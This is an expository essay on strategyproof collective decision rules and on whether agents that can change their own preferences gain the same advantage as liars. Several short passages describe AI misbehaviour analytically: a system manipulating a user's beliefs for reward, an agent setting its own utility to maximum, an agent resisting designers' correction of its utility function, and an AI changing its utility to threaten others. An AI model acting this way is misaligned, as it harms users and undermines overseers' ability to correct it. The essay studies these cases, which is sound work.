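# Misreporting Preferences and Genuinely Changing Them: What Strategyproofness Covers and What It Misses

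## What strategyproof rules guarantee and what they take as fixed

A strategyproof rule is a procedure for making a collective decision in which no participant can do better by lying about what they want. The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one choice, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that builds and compares such procedures. Standard cases include elections, auctions and votes on a shared budget. Lying matters because the procedure relies on what people say they want, and a good compromise between stated preferences may be a bad one between real preferences. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that lying also leaves poorly informed voters with less effective votes than well-informed ones, and hides how popular a losing candidate really was.

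The guarantee applies to agents whose preferences stay fixed throughout the decision. This is a reasonable assumption for a voter on election day, but less obviously reasonable for an agent that can rewrite its own preferences, as a software agent might. Such an agent can adopt the preference that would be useful to report and then report it truthfully, an option the theory leaves out.

### Preferences, reports and mechanisms

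A preference here is a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. The usual requirements, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, are that the ranking is complete (it covers every pair of outcomes) and transitive (someone who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c). A utility function represents the ranking by assigning each outcome x a number u(x), higher for outcomes the agent likes better.

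When outcomes are certain, only the order of an agent's utilities matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c describe the same ranking as 3, 1 and 0. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the utilities matter too. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh that uses these numbers, a coin flip between a and c has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 prefers a certain b, while the agent with 3, 1 and 0 prefers the coin flip.

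The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the general notion of a mechanism in 1960. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome, which may include payments, to every possible collection of messages. In a direct mechanism, the simplest kind, each agent's message is a statement of its own preference, called its report. A mechanism, or rule, is then a function f that turns a list of reports, one per agent, into one outcome.

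This set-up does not ensure that reports are accurate. An agent misreports when it states a preference it does not have, and under many familiar rules an agent can benefit from misreporting. Conitzer and Walsh describe a three-voter election in which the candidate with the most first places wins and alphabetical order breaks ties. One voter puts a first and another puts b first. The third voter prefers c, then b, then a. If this voter votes honestly, the three candidates tie and a wins, which is the voter's last choice. If the voter puts b first instead, b wins, which is the voter's second choice.

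### The guarantee

A rule is strategyproof if reporting one's current preference is never worse for an agent than any other report, whatever the others report. Write u_i for agent i's utility function, u_-i for the list of everyone else's reports, and r for any report that agent i might make instead of the true one. The rule f is strategyproof when

```
u_i(f(u_i, u_-i)) ≥ u_i(f(r, u_-i))
```

for every agent i, every u_i, every u_-i and every r. On the left stands the value to the agent of the outcome that honesty brings, on the right the value of the outcome that r brings. Game theorists call honesty a dominant strategy in this case: it is at least as good as anything else no matter what the others do. The agent has no need to guess the others' reports or to trust them. As Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, remark, the incentive survives even if the other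 agents report falsely out of plain irrationality.

The inequality uses u_i in two roles. Inside f, it is a report, which the agent can replace with r. Outside f, it is the utility function used to evaluate both outcomes, and the agent does not choose it. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, builds this fixed standard into the definition of manipulation. A voter manipulates a scheme when a false ballot secures a better result than the honest ballot would have, measured on the voter's true utility scale. The inequality must hold for every possible u_i, but each case compares two reports by an agent with one preference, so it never compares having one preference with having another.

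Strategyproofness can also be defined in terms of menus, which are often easier to work with. Agent i's menu is the set of outcomes it could bring about by varying its own report while the others' reports stay fixed. The agent's report affects which outcome is chosen from the menu, but not what the menu contains. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always leads to an outcome that the agent likes at least as much as everything else on its menu.

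### Three small rules

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to set a budget between 0 and 100. Ana's ideal level, or peak, is 50, Ben's is 40 and Cleo's is 30. Their preferences are single-peaked, which means that each person likes the budget less as it moves away from their peak in either direction. A report is the peak a person states.

The mean rule sets the budget at the average of the reports. If all three people are honest, the result is (50 + 40 + 30)/3 = 40. But if Ana reports 80, the average moves to (80 + 40 + 30)/3 = 50, which is what she wants. In general, with n people and the others' reports adding up to S, someone who wants level t does best by reporting nt − S, or the nearer end of the scale if that number falls outside it. Everyone therefore has a reason to misreport unless the level they want is 0, 100 or the average of the others' reports.

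Ben and Cleo can also misreport. The only combination in which none of the three would want to change their own report is 100 from Ana, 20 from Ben and 0 from Cleo. The average is again 40, but all three have lied to reach it, including Ben, who wanted 40 all along.

The median rule sets the budget at the middle report. Honest reports of 30, 40 and 50 give 40 here too. If Ana reports 80 instead of 50, or any other number above 40, the budget stays at 40. If she reports less than 40, the budget falls, moving further from her peak. Her menu, the set of budgets she can reach by changing her report, runs from 30 to 40, and honesty gets her the level she likes best on it. Cleo, whose peak is 30, can only raise the budget by misreporting, and Ben already has the budget he wants. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of people. Someone whose peak is above the median can change the median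 only by reporting a peak below it, which moves the median further from their true peak.

*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with discovering in 1948 that this rule is strategyproof and selects the Condorcet winner, the level that beats every other level in a head-to-head majority vote. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) showed that when agents with single-peaked preferences report only their peaks, every rule that is strategyproof, efficient and unaffected by who cast which ballot is a median of the agents' ballots and a smaller number of fixed ballots.

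This result depends on single-peakedness. Suppose Ana wants the money for a bridge that costs 50. A budget of 30 would pay for a decent ferry, but 40 would pay for most of a bridge and no ferry. She therefore ranks 50 first, 30 second and 40 last. If the other two reports are 30 and 40, an honest report of 50 makes the median 40, her last choice. If she falsely reports 30, the median is 30, which she prefers.

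In a second-price auction for a single item, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at v gains v − p by winning at price p, and nothing by losing. Vickrey proposed this procedure in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and argued that the best bid is one's full value. Say the item is worth 70 to Ana and the highest rival bid is 50. Any bid above 50 wins at a price of 50, so bidding slightly less than 70 saves her nothing, and bidding less than 50 loses her a gain of 20. If the highest rival bid is 90, she can win only by paying 90, which would leave her 20 worse off. Her menu has two options, "nothing" and "the item at the highest rival bid", and she always gets the better one by bidding 70.

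Neither Vickrey's argument nor the definition of strategyproofness covers collusion. The definition applies to one agent's report at a time, so it offers no protection against two bidders who agree beforehand to bid low.

### Why so few rules qualify

Both rules are strategyproof for restricted kinds of preferences. The budget-setters have single-peaked preferences. The bidders all prefer a lower price to a higher one, and none of them cares which rival wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that very few rules are strategyproof without some restriction of this kind.

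The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns deterministic rules, which pick a single outcome for each combination of reports without using chance. It applies when agents may have and report any ranking of the outcomes, and when at least three outcomes can win, each under some combination of reports. Under these conditions, every strategyproof deterministic rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular agent always gets their favourite of the outcomes that can win, whatever the others report.

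The conditions matter. With only two possible outcomes, ordinary majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator. Using chance also allows some strategyproof rules without a dictator, but not many. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that, when voters submit rankings without ties, every strategyproof scheme that uses chance is a lottery over rules that either respond to only one voter's ballot or confine the result to a fixed pair of options. One example, which few people would want to use to govern a country, is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice.

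Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, ties the result to Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem about collective rankings, but menus show more directly why it holds. Under a strategyproof rule with two agents, Ana and Ben, Ana's report fixes Ben's menu, and the rule picks Ben's favourite outcome on it. A few preliminary steps, omitted here, establish that Ben's menu depends only on which outcome Ana ranks first, that this outcome is always on the menu, and that an outcome they both rank first always wins.

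Suppose that when Ana ranks x first, Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. If Ana ranks x first and z above y, and Ben ranks z first and y second, the outcome is y because z is not on Ben's menu. If Ana had claimed to rank z first, both would have put z first and z would have won. She prefers z to y, so she gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof. Ben's menu must therefore contain either x alone or every possible outcome.

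Ben's menu also can't contain a single item for some of Ana's first choices and everything for others. Suppose it contains only x when she ranks x first, and everything when she ranks y first. If she actually ranks y first and x above z, and Ben's favourite is z, then z wins. She could get x instead by falsely ranking it first, so the rule would not be strategyproof. Therefore either the menu always contains only Ana's first choice, which makes her the dictator, or it always contains everything, which makes Ben the dictator.

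The argument depends on Ana being able to rank x first and z above y for any three outcomes. Let x, y and z be budgets of 30, 40 and 50. Someone who likes 30 best and prefers 50 to 40 does not have single-peaked preferences. If nobody has such a ranking, the argument fails, which is why it does not apply to the median rule. But a designer cannot make voters' preferences single-peaked by restricting ballots. Conitzer and Walsh consider invalidating every ballot that is not single-peaked, but object that this would simply force some voters to misreport.

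### The interface layer

Because there are so few strategyproof rules to choose from, one worry is that some rule under which everyone lies skilfully might lead to better decisions than any rule under which people tell the truth. Mechanism designers have a general answer in the revelation principle, which Conitzer and Sandholm explain through a construction.

Adding an interface layer between the agents and any mechanism, even one that encourages lying, creates a new mechanism in which agents have no reason to lie. Each agent enters a preference, and the layer computes the report that an agent with this preference would have submitted strategically and sends it to the original mechanism. The results are the same as before, but agents gain nothing by entering a false preference, because the layer already submits the strategic report for them.

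For example, in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays their own bid. Bidding one's full value guarantees a gain of zero, so bidders bid less than their value. Vickrey showed that if N bidders draw their values from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value in equilibrium, which is half when there are two bidders. An interface layer for the two-bidder auction halves each stated value and submits the result as a bid. A bidder who values the item at 80 enters 80, and the layer bids 40, which is what the bidder would have bid anyway.

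This incentive to be honest is weaker than the one in the second-price auction. A bidder who found out that the rival had entered 20 would enter 21 instead of 80, and pay 10.50 instead of 40. Telling the layer the truth is best only on average, given the bidder's beliefs about the rival's value, and only if the rival is honest too. Game theorists call this a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Walsh note that the construction yields a strategyproof mechanism only if every agent had a dominant strategy in the original one. They also report the criticism that the principle assumes agents have unlimited computing power. When agents cannot work out their best lie, a mechanism that gives them reason to lie can sometimes outperform every truthful one.

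The construction also helps in thinking about agents that can change themselves. The strategic reports still exist, but software inside the mechanism now computes them from the preference the agent entered. Everything this layer does serves that preference, which is ideal for an agent whose preference is fixed.

### The preference that nobody chooses

In all of this, the agent *has* a preference and *chooses* a report. In Conitzer and Sandholm's formal model, a probability distribution determines each agent's type, which encodes its preferences, and the agent decides only what to report about its type. They were already thinking about software agents, and expected manipulative reporting to become a growing problem because an expert could write a program's reporting strategy once and then copy it to many agents. They did not consider that somebody might edit the program's preferences in the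 same way.

Social choice theorists recognize that preferences can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberative polls, in which researchers ask participants for their rankings before and after a group discussion. The findings are consistent with the hypothesis that discussion brings people closer to single-peakedness. But these changes are a by-product of the discussion, and no one changes their preferences in order to influence a result.

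The same encyclopedia article uses one pair of elections to illustrate both a real difference in preferences and a misreport. Fifteen voters rank four options under the Borda count, which gives four points for first place, three for second, and so on. Individual 1 ranks the options y, x, z, w, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. If individual 1 instead submits x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 52 to 51. The article first compares two electorates, in one of which individual 1 really has the second ranking. Later it uses the same ballots, totals and winners to show individual 1 lying.

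The standard definition counts the lie as a manipulation and treats the other ranking as belonging to a different voter. But a voter who could deliberately adopt that ranking would get x elected with an honest ballot. Strategyproofness compares the reports available to an agent while u_i stays fixed, so it does not settle what happens to the guarantee when the agent can choose u_i.

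## What counts as a genuine change, and which preference judges the result

Suppose an agent can choose its own preference. Let u be its original preference, the one it has before it considers changing itself for the sake of the decision. Let v be a preference it might adopt, and let r be its report. An honest agent keeps u and reports u. A liar keeps u but reports v. An adopter changes its preference to v and then truthfully reports v.

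The liar and the adopter both report r = v, so the outcome is the same if everyone else's reports are the same. In the budget example, Ana started with a peak of 50 and reports 80, which raises the average from 40 to 50. If she lied, she now has exactly the budget she wants, but if she really adopted a peak of 80, the budget is 30 short of what she wants and she will presumably keep pushing for more.

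### A test for genuine change

The two Anas differ in their later behaviour, which suggests a working test. A change from u to v is genuine if v guides the agent's later choices, including those that nobody observes and those made outside the mechanism.

Both additions are needed. A liar who expects scrutiny will keep up the act while watched. If the same averaging rule applies every year, a liar also has a reason to report 80 every year, so consistency inside the mechanism proves little. But if a colleague lets Ana set the figure for a similar budget by herself, with no vote and no record of who wrote it, she will write 50 if she was lying and 80 if she has really come to prefer it.

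This works better as a definition than as a detection method, because nobody can directly check the unobserved choices. It also makes genuineness a matter of degree, since v may guide only some choices, or guide all of them for only a week. An agent that claims to have kept u but never again acts on it in any circumstances would count as having genuinely changed. That seems acceptable here, where preferences matter because of the choices they lead to.

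### Can anyone adopt a preference at will?

For people, the standard reason for doubt comes from a thought experiment about intentions. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. An infallible brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money arrives the next morning, hours before you are due to drink. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind.

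You can't seriously intend at midnight to drink the toxin, even though a million dollars is well worth a day's illness and people form intentions all the time. You can foresee that by the afternoon the money will either be in the bank or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself, and the million is a reason only to *have* the intention, not to drink.

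The same difficulty applies to preferences. If preferring a budget of 80 would be useful to Ana, she has a reason to have that preference, but this doesn't make a budget of 80 seem any better to her. Planning to switch back afterwards doesn't help either. Just as someone who plans to drop the intention after midnight never had it, an agent that will return to u as soon as the votes are in has a weak claim to have adopted v.

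The scanner matters because it makes lying useless. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70–80% for both true and false statements, so with current equipment, someone who falsely claimed the intention would still collect the million 20–30% of the time.

Kavka's contract also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, arranging to forget the relevant facts, and setting up outside incentives, such as a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink. It has to forbid them because they might well work. His argument therefore counts against changing one's mind by an effort of will, but has little bearing on changing it by technical means such as hypnosis, and an agent that can edit its own preferences always has something similar available.

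### Preferences that shift without being chosen

People's preferences do shift in experiments without their deciding to change them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. In the other cases they generally defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

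On its own, this could just mean that people lose track of what they chose, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) added a second round in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Forty people went through fifteen pairs of faces with three swaps, then chose between all the pairs again with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the comparison pairs, where the experimenter had handed over the face they chose. The figure was 56.6% for swapped pairs and 43.8% for swaps they had failed to notice, so after more than half of the unnoticed swaps they now chose the face they had earlier turned down.

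The participants also rated the faces one at a time at the end of the session. In the comparison pairs, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a ten-point scale. In the swapped pairs, they rated it 0.2 points higher. Looking longer at the rejected face does not explain the change. In a follow-up experiment, people who held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, stuck to their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had been tricked.

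These shifts pass part of the test, because they carried over to new choices and to a rating task unlike the one that produced them, but all within one session and while the experimenter was watching. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a study with more at stake, conducted on the streets of two Swedish cities during the 2010 election campaign. The experimenters secretly reversed some of people's answers to a twelve-question political survey, asked them to justify the altered answers, and added up the answers to show which coalition they favoured. Participants noticed about 20% of the alterations. By the end, 10% had switched their stated voting intention from one side to the other, and another 22% had gone from firm support to undecided. Their actual votes would have been a much better test, but the study measured only what they told the experimenter.

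Such changes vary in how long they last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues moved some of 140 participants' answers to the opposite side of an agree–disagree scale. Participants accepted about half of these altered answers as their own. When they answered the same questions again a few minutes later, they had crossed to the other side on 73% of the issues where they had accepted a false answer. A week later, the figure was 41%. On issues where the researchers had not altered the answer, it was 11% and then 12%. The shift was larger among people asked to argue for the false answer, and the results held up in a second experiment with 232 people. An earlier study with faces, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, found no effect after a week.

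It would be hard to use this effect on oneself because the tricks depend on a false belief about what one chose, although the effect may not require that belief to last. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people's liking for faces they had "chosen" rose even after they learned that the choices had been random. The mechanism is also unclear. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) consider cognitive dissonance, memory, reinforcement and a need for consistency as explanations, but do not settle on one.

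The evidence from people shows that preferences can change, sometimes for a week or more, but that the person who holds them doesn't control the change. Software's preferences might be controllable, either by its operator or by the software itself. The rest of this section assumes that they are and that changing them takes no effort or resources. It leaves aside whether a language model has an original preference to change.

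### Two verdicts on one auction

After an agent's preference changes, its result can be judged by the old preference or the new one. Suppose an agent in a second-price auction values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 15. If it bids 10, it loses the auction and gains nothing. If it instead adopts a value of 20 and truthfully bids 20, it wins and pays 15, which is a loss of 5 by its old value and a gain of 5 by its new one.

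The agent loses 5 by the original standard, which judges outcomes by u, because it has paid 15 for an item worth 10. A liar who still valued the item at 10 but bid 20 would have lost the same amount. The agent whose value really changed gains 5 by the adopted standard, which judges outcomes by v, because the item is now worth 20 to it.

Strategyproofness can't settle whether a change in preference was a mistake, because it supports both answers. If an agent's value changes from 10 to 20, its best bid is 10 under the original value and 20 under the new one. Judged by the original value, the change was a mistake, but after the change the agent will be glad that it didn't bid 10.

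Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the same problem in AI systems that change their users' preferences. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but once converted, he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Judging everything by Bob's initial preference avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one.

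Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either favours influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour. They also point out that the influence can look desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard.

A compromise is to use both standards at once. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose the worldview through which they will judge their experiences, and who weigh their current worldview against the one they anticipate having. In the formula that Bernheim and colleagues use, the current worldview gets a weight of λ and the new one gets 1 − λ. Applied to the auction, adopting a value of 20 is worth

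```
(1 − λ) × 5 + λ × (−5) = 5 − 10λ
```

which is positive if λ is below one half. An agent that gives its original preference less than half the weight will make the change, and one that gives it more than half will not.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In the auction the agent had one alternative preference to consider. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when an agent can switch to any utility function, at any time, for free. At each step t their agent picks an ordinary action and also the utility function u_{t+1} that it will have next. (The subscripts here count steps, not agents.) Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ < 1 per step. It could value its plans in three ways:

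```
hedonistic:  E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_{k+1}(h_k) ]
ignorant:    E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]
realistic:   E_real[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]
```

The sums run over every step k from t onwards, and h_k is the history through step k, excluding self-modifications. E_same is the expected value if the agent makes all later choices using its present policy (its way of choosing actions). E_real is the expected value if the agent makes each of those choices using the policy it has by then, after any self-modifications.

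A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that point, and so uses the adopted standard. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always equals 1. Every step then gets the highest possible score, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Their example is a chess program with a buggy text interface that accepts ordinary moves but also a command to set the program's utility to 1. Once the program has sent this command, it gets a utility of 1 however the game goes. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later actions.

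An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now. It therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, and may make a ruinous change by accident. An ignorant bidder who originally valued an item at 10 could adopt a value of 20 for some passing reason and then, a week later, pay 18 for another copy. It would not have anticipated the resulting loss of 8 by its original standard.

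A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts that it will act on whatever preference it adopts. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to is also optimal by its original utility function, u_1, in all the situations that actually arise. If a new policy would do worse by u_1 in some situation that could arise, installing it has a lower expected u_1-value than carrying on as before, so the agent won't install it. Harmless changes, such as faster code for the same behaviour, remain possible. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, because a program that valued every position equally would win fewer games.

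This stability is not always welcome. If the designers specified u_1 badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

### Why the adopted standard leaves a rule nothing to do

The hedonistic agent's trick works under any collective decision rule. Suppose the agent adopts a preference w with w(x) = 1 for every outcome x. Every report, truthful or not, then gives it 1, so the strategyproofness inequality becomes 1 ≥ 1. This holds for the median rule, the mean rule, a dictatorship and a rule that ignores the reports. The choice of rule therefore can't give such an agent a reason to be honest or to lie.

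Banning total indifference would not help much. Under the mean rule, suppose Ben and Cleo report 40 and 30. If Ana adopts a peak of 35 and reports it, the budget is (35 + 40 + 30)/3 = 35, exactly what she now wants. Her new preference is an ordinary single-peaked one and she has no reason to misreport it, but the budget is further from her original peak than the 40 she would have got by reporting that peak honestly.

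Giving the adopted standard only a little weight doesn't solve the problem either, at least when v has no upper limit. If the bidder with an original value of 10 sets λ at 0.99 and adopts a value of 1,000, the formula gives 0.01 × 985 − 0.99 × 5 = 4.9, so the change still looks worthwhile. Adopting a value of 10,000 would give an even higher result.

The informative case is therefore an agent that plans by its original standard, u. It can't count a change as a success merely because it will be pleased afterwards. It adopts a new preference, v, only if having v leads to a better outcome by u, which can depend on the rule.

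The result about realistic agents doesn't rule out an agent genuinely changing its preferences, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's environment responds to its actions and never to its self-modifications. Kavka's billionaire violates this assumption by paying for a state of mind. A realistic agent that could edit its preferences would give itself a strong enough desire to drink the toxin, intend at midnight to drink it, and collect the million. It would then really drink it and be ill for a day, but by its original preferences the million is well worth the illness.

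## Why free self-modification in a single decision is equivalent to misreporting

Before a collective decision, an agent that plans by its original preference u can report u honestly, lie by reporting some other preference v, or adopt v and then report it. Suppose the others report u_-i in every case. The rule f then gives these outcomes, with these values to the agent:

```
            outcome         value by u
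honesty:    f(u, u_-i)      u(f(u, u_-i))
lying:      f(v, u_-i)      u(f(v, u_-i))
adoption:   f(v, u_-i)      u(f(v, u_-i))
```

The last two lines are identical. The rule's only input is the list of reports, and the liar and the adopter submit the same report, so they get the same outcome. Both value that outcome by u, which the liar still has and the adopter had when it decided whether to change. If lying with v would gain the agent 3 units of u, so would adopting v.

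The argument also covers mixed plans, in which the agent adopts v but reports some third preference r. The outcome is f(r, u_-i), which is worth u(f(r, u_-i)), and neither depends on v. The agent therefore has the same menu of outcomes whether or not it can change itself. Adopting v may affect which of these outcomes the agent gets, but the agent could have gotten the same one by lying.

The equivalence still holds if the agent is unsure what the others will report, since one can replace each value by its expectation. This is easy to see in Conitzer and Sandholm's notation, where an agent's utility is u_i(θ_i, o). The type θ_i encodes the agent's preference, and the outcome o depends on all the reported types. Lying and adopting a new preference both change the type used to determine o, but the original type θ_i still determines what that outcome is worth.

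The equivalence therefore also holds for the weaker guarantee of a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. An agent in this equilibrium gains nothing on average by adopting a different preference, as long as the others report honestly and their preferences follow the expected distribution. If the others modify themselves, their preferences may no longer follow that distribution. Strategyproofness avoids this problem because it holds for every u_-i, however the others came to report it.

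### What adoption can and can't gain

If f is strategyproof, then by definition u(f(u, u_-i)) is at least as large as u(f(v, u_-i)) for every v. The second quantity is the same whether the agent adopts v or falsely reports it, so a strategyproof rule gives an agent no reason to adopt a different preference.

The guarantee has to cover only the agent's original preference. Suppose Ana, whose preference is single-peaked with a peak of 50, faces the median rule and adopts the bridge-lover's ranking from the earlier example, with 50 first, 30 second and 40 last. If the other two reports are 30 and 40, she will now falsely report 30 and get a budget of 30, which she prefers to 40 under her new ranking. Honestly reporting 50 would have given her 40, which is closer to her original peak. So although her new preference falls outside the guarantee and leads her to lie, she gains nothing by her original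 standard.

If a rule isn't strategyproof, some agent with preference u can gain by reporting a different preference v, given certain reports by the others. If the agent can adopt v, it can make the same gain with an honest report. So every rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows can be manipulated by lying can also be manipulated by adopting a preference.

In the three-voter election described earlier, a voter who prefers c, then b, then a can stop a from winning by voting for b. If the voter dislikes lying, they could instead change their preferences to b, then c, then a, and vote for b sincerely. Either way b wins, which is better than a by the voter's original ranking.

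An agent that is willing and able to lie about its preferences gains nothing more from being able to change them. Adopting new preferences matters for agents that won't or can't lie.

Suppose a designer reads agents' preferences directly, perhaps by inspecting a program's code, instead of asking for them. If preferences were fixed, agents could not manipulate any rule, because they could not lie. But an agent that can edit its preference before the inspection can still reach every outcome it could have reached by lying. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not make the mean rule strategyproof for such agents. The designer would need to know what each agent wanted before the agent considered the decision, and inspecting its present preference doesn't reveal that.

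### The mean and the median again

Dora, Emil and Finn have to set a budget between 0 and 100. Dora's and Emil's ideal level is 40, and Finn's is 60. All three have single-peaked preferences.

Under the mean rule, honest reports give (40 + 40 + 60)/3 = 46.7. If Finn reports 100, the budget is (40 + 40 + 100)/3 = 60, which is his ideal. If he instead adopts an ideal of 100 and reports it honestly, the budget is also 60. The original Finn is equally happy with both, although the new Finn wishes the budget were 40 higher. Finn's menu runs from 26.7, if he reports 0, to 60, if he reports 100.

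Under the median rule, honest reports give a budget of 40. If Finn reports 100, the middle report is still 40, whether he is misreporting or really wants 100. Because the other two reports are both 40, his menu contains only 40, so he can't move the budget by misreporting or by changing his preferences.

Adopting an extreme ideal can still hurt Finn under the median rule. If Emil had reported 80, the reports would have been 40, 60 and 80, and Finn would have got his ideal of 60 by reporting it honestly. If he had adopted an ideal of 100, he would have got 80. The change never helps him, and whether it hurts him depends on what the others report. If he doesn't know what they will report, he has a mild reason to keep his original ideal.

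### When the new preference chooses the report

So far the adopter has reported its new preference honestly. But after the change it acts on v when it fills in the ballot, so it may want to misreport v if the rule rewards lying.

The upper limit of 100 hides this problem in Finn's case. Once he has adopted an ideal of 100, he wants the mean to be 100, but he can't report more than 100, so the budget only reaches 60. Without an upper limit, the new Finn would report 220, because the three reports need to add up to 300 and Dora's and Emil's add up to 80. The mean would then be (40 + 40 + 220)/3 = 100. That is 40 away from his original ideal, whereas an honest report without self-modification would have left the budget only 13.3 away.

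Finn made the same mistake as the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. He planned for a successor who would report 100, but he was creating one who would report 220.

The same thing can happen in the earlier auction, where the winner pays its own bid and each of two bidders bids half its value. Suppose their values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A bidder with a value of 80 bids 40, wins 80% of the time and gains 40 when it wins, for an expected gain of 32. An honest bid of 80 would always win but gain nothing. To get the 32 without lying, the bidder might adopt a value of 40 and plan to bid it honestly. But once its value is 40, it will bid 20 and win only 40% of the time. Measured by its original value, it gains 60 when it wins, so its expected gain is 24, which is more than it would get by bidding 80 honestly but less than the 32 it would get by lying.

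In both cases, the agent would have done better to stay as it was and lie. This holds in general when the new preference chooses the report. Write r_v for the report that an agent with preference v would choose, and r_u for the one that an agent with preference u would choose. Then

```
u(f(r_v, u_-i)) ≤ u(f(r_u, u_-i))
```

because r_u is by definition the best report for u. An agent that expects its successor to report strategically can't do better than to have the preference it already has.

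Adoption reproduces the gain from a lie in two situations. In the first, the new agent reports honestly, either because it is committed to honesty or because the designer reads its preference directly. For example, a Finn whose ideal of 100 goes straight into the average gets a budget of exactly 60, even with no upper limit. In the second, the new agent's favourite item on the menu is the outcome the original agent wanted. For example, the voter who came to prefer b has no reason to vote for anything else.

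Strategyproof rules avoid this complication. If an agent adopts any preference v that the guarantee covers, it can do no better than to report v honestly.

### Five conditions

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. It uses five conditions, and each can fail:

- The agent judges the outcome by its original preference. If it uses the adopted one, it can gain by changing itself under any rule, even a strategyproof one.
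- Changing is free. If it costs more than lying does, the agent will prefer to lie, and if lying is the more expensive option, it will prefer to change.
- Everything the agent cares about runs through this one outcome. If the new preference will also guide later choices, the agent has to take these into account.
- The others don't react to the change. If they notice it and respond with different reports, the agent faces a different menu.
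- The agent can adopt exactly the preferences that it can report. If it can report more than it can adopt, some lies have no honest counterpart, and if it can adopt more than it can report, it may end up with a preference that the ballot has no way to express.

Costs can affect whether a rule is truthful, as well as whether an agent lies or changes its preferences. Wu (2016), in *The revelation principle does not always hold*, argues that when strategies are costly, equilibrium and truthfulness should be defined using an agent's profit, which includes these costs, instead of its utility alone. A rule that is truthful when only utility is considered may then not be truthful once costs are included.

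If others react to self-modification, it can also become a tool with no equivalent in a secret ballot. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI might change its utility function to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. They note that others must be able to at least partly observe the function. In the notation used here, u_-i would then depend on v, so the liar and the adopter would no longer face the same reports.

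### A rule that modifies agents in advance

A designer who expects agents to modify their preferences could try to make the changes for them. The designer takes an existing rule, works out how each agent would change its preferences under that rule, and builds a new rule that applies the existing one to the changed preferences. Agents enter their original preferences into the new rule. If it makes the changes they would have made, they should have no reason to change themselves beforehand. The designer can start from any rule, including a bargaining procedure in which agents gain weight by changing how strongly they want things.

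This is the revelation principle applied to adoption. Conitzer and Sandholm describe an interface layer that takes the preference an agent enters and submits the agent's best lie to the old rule. The layer used here submits the preference the agent would have adopted. Since the best lie and the best preference to adopt are the same v, both layers give the old rule the same input and produce the same outcome.

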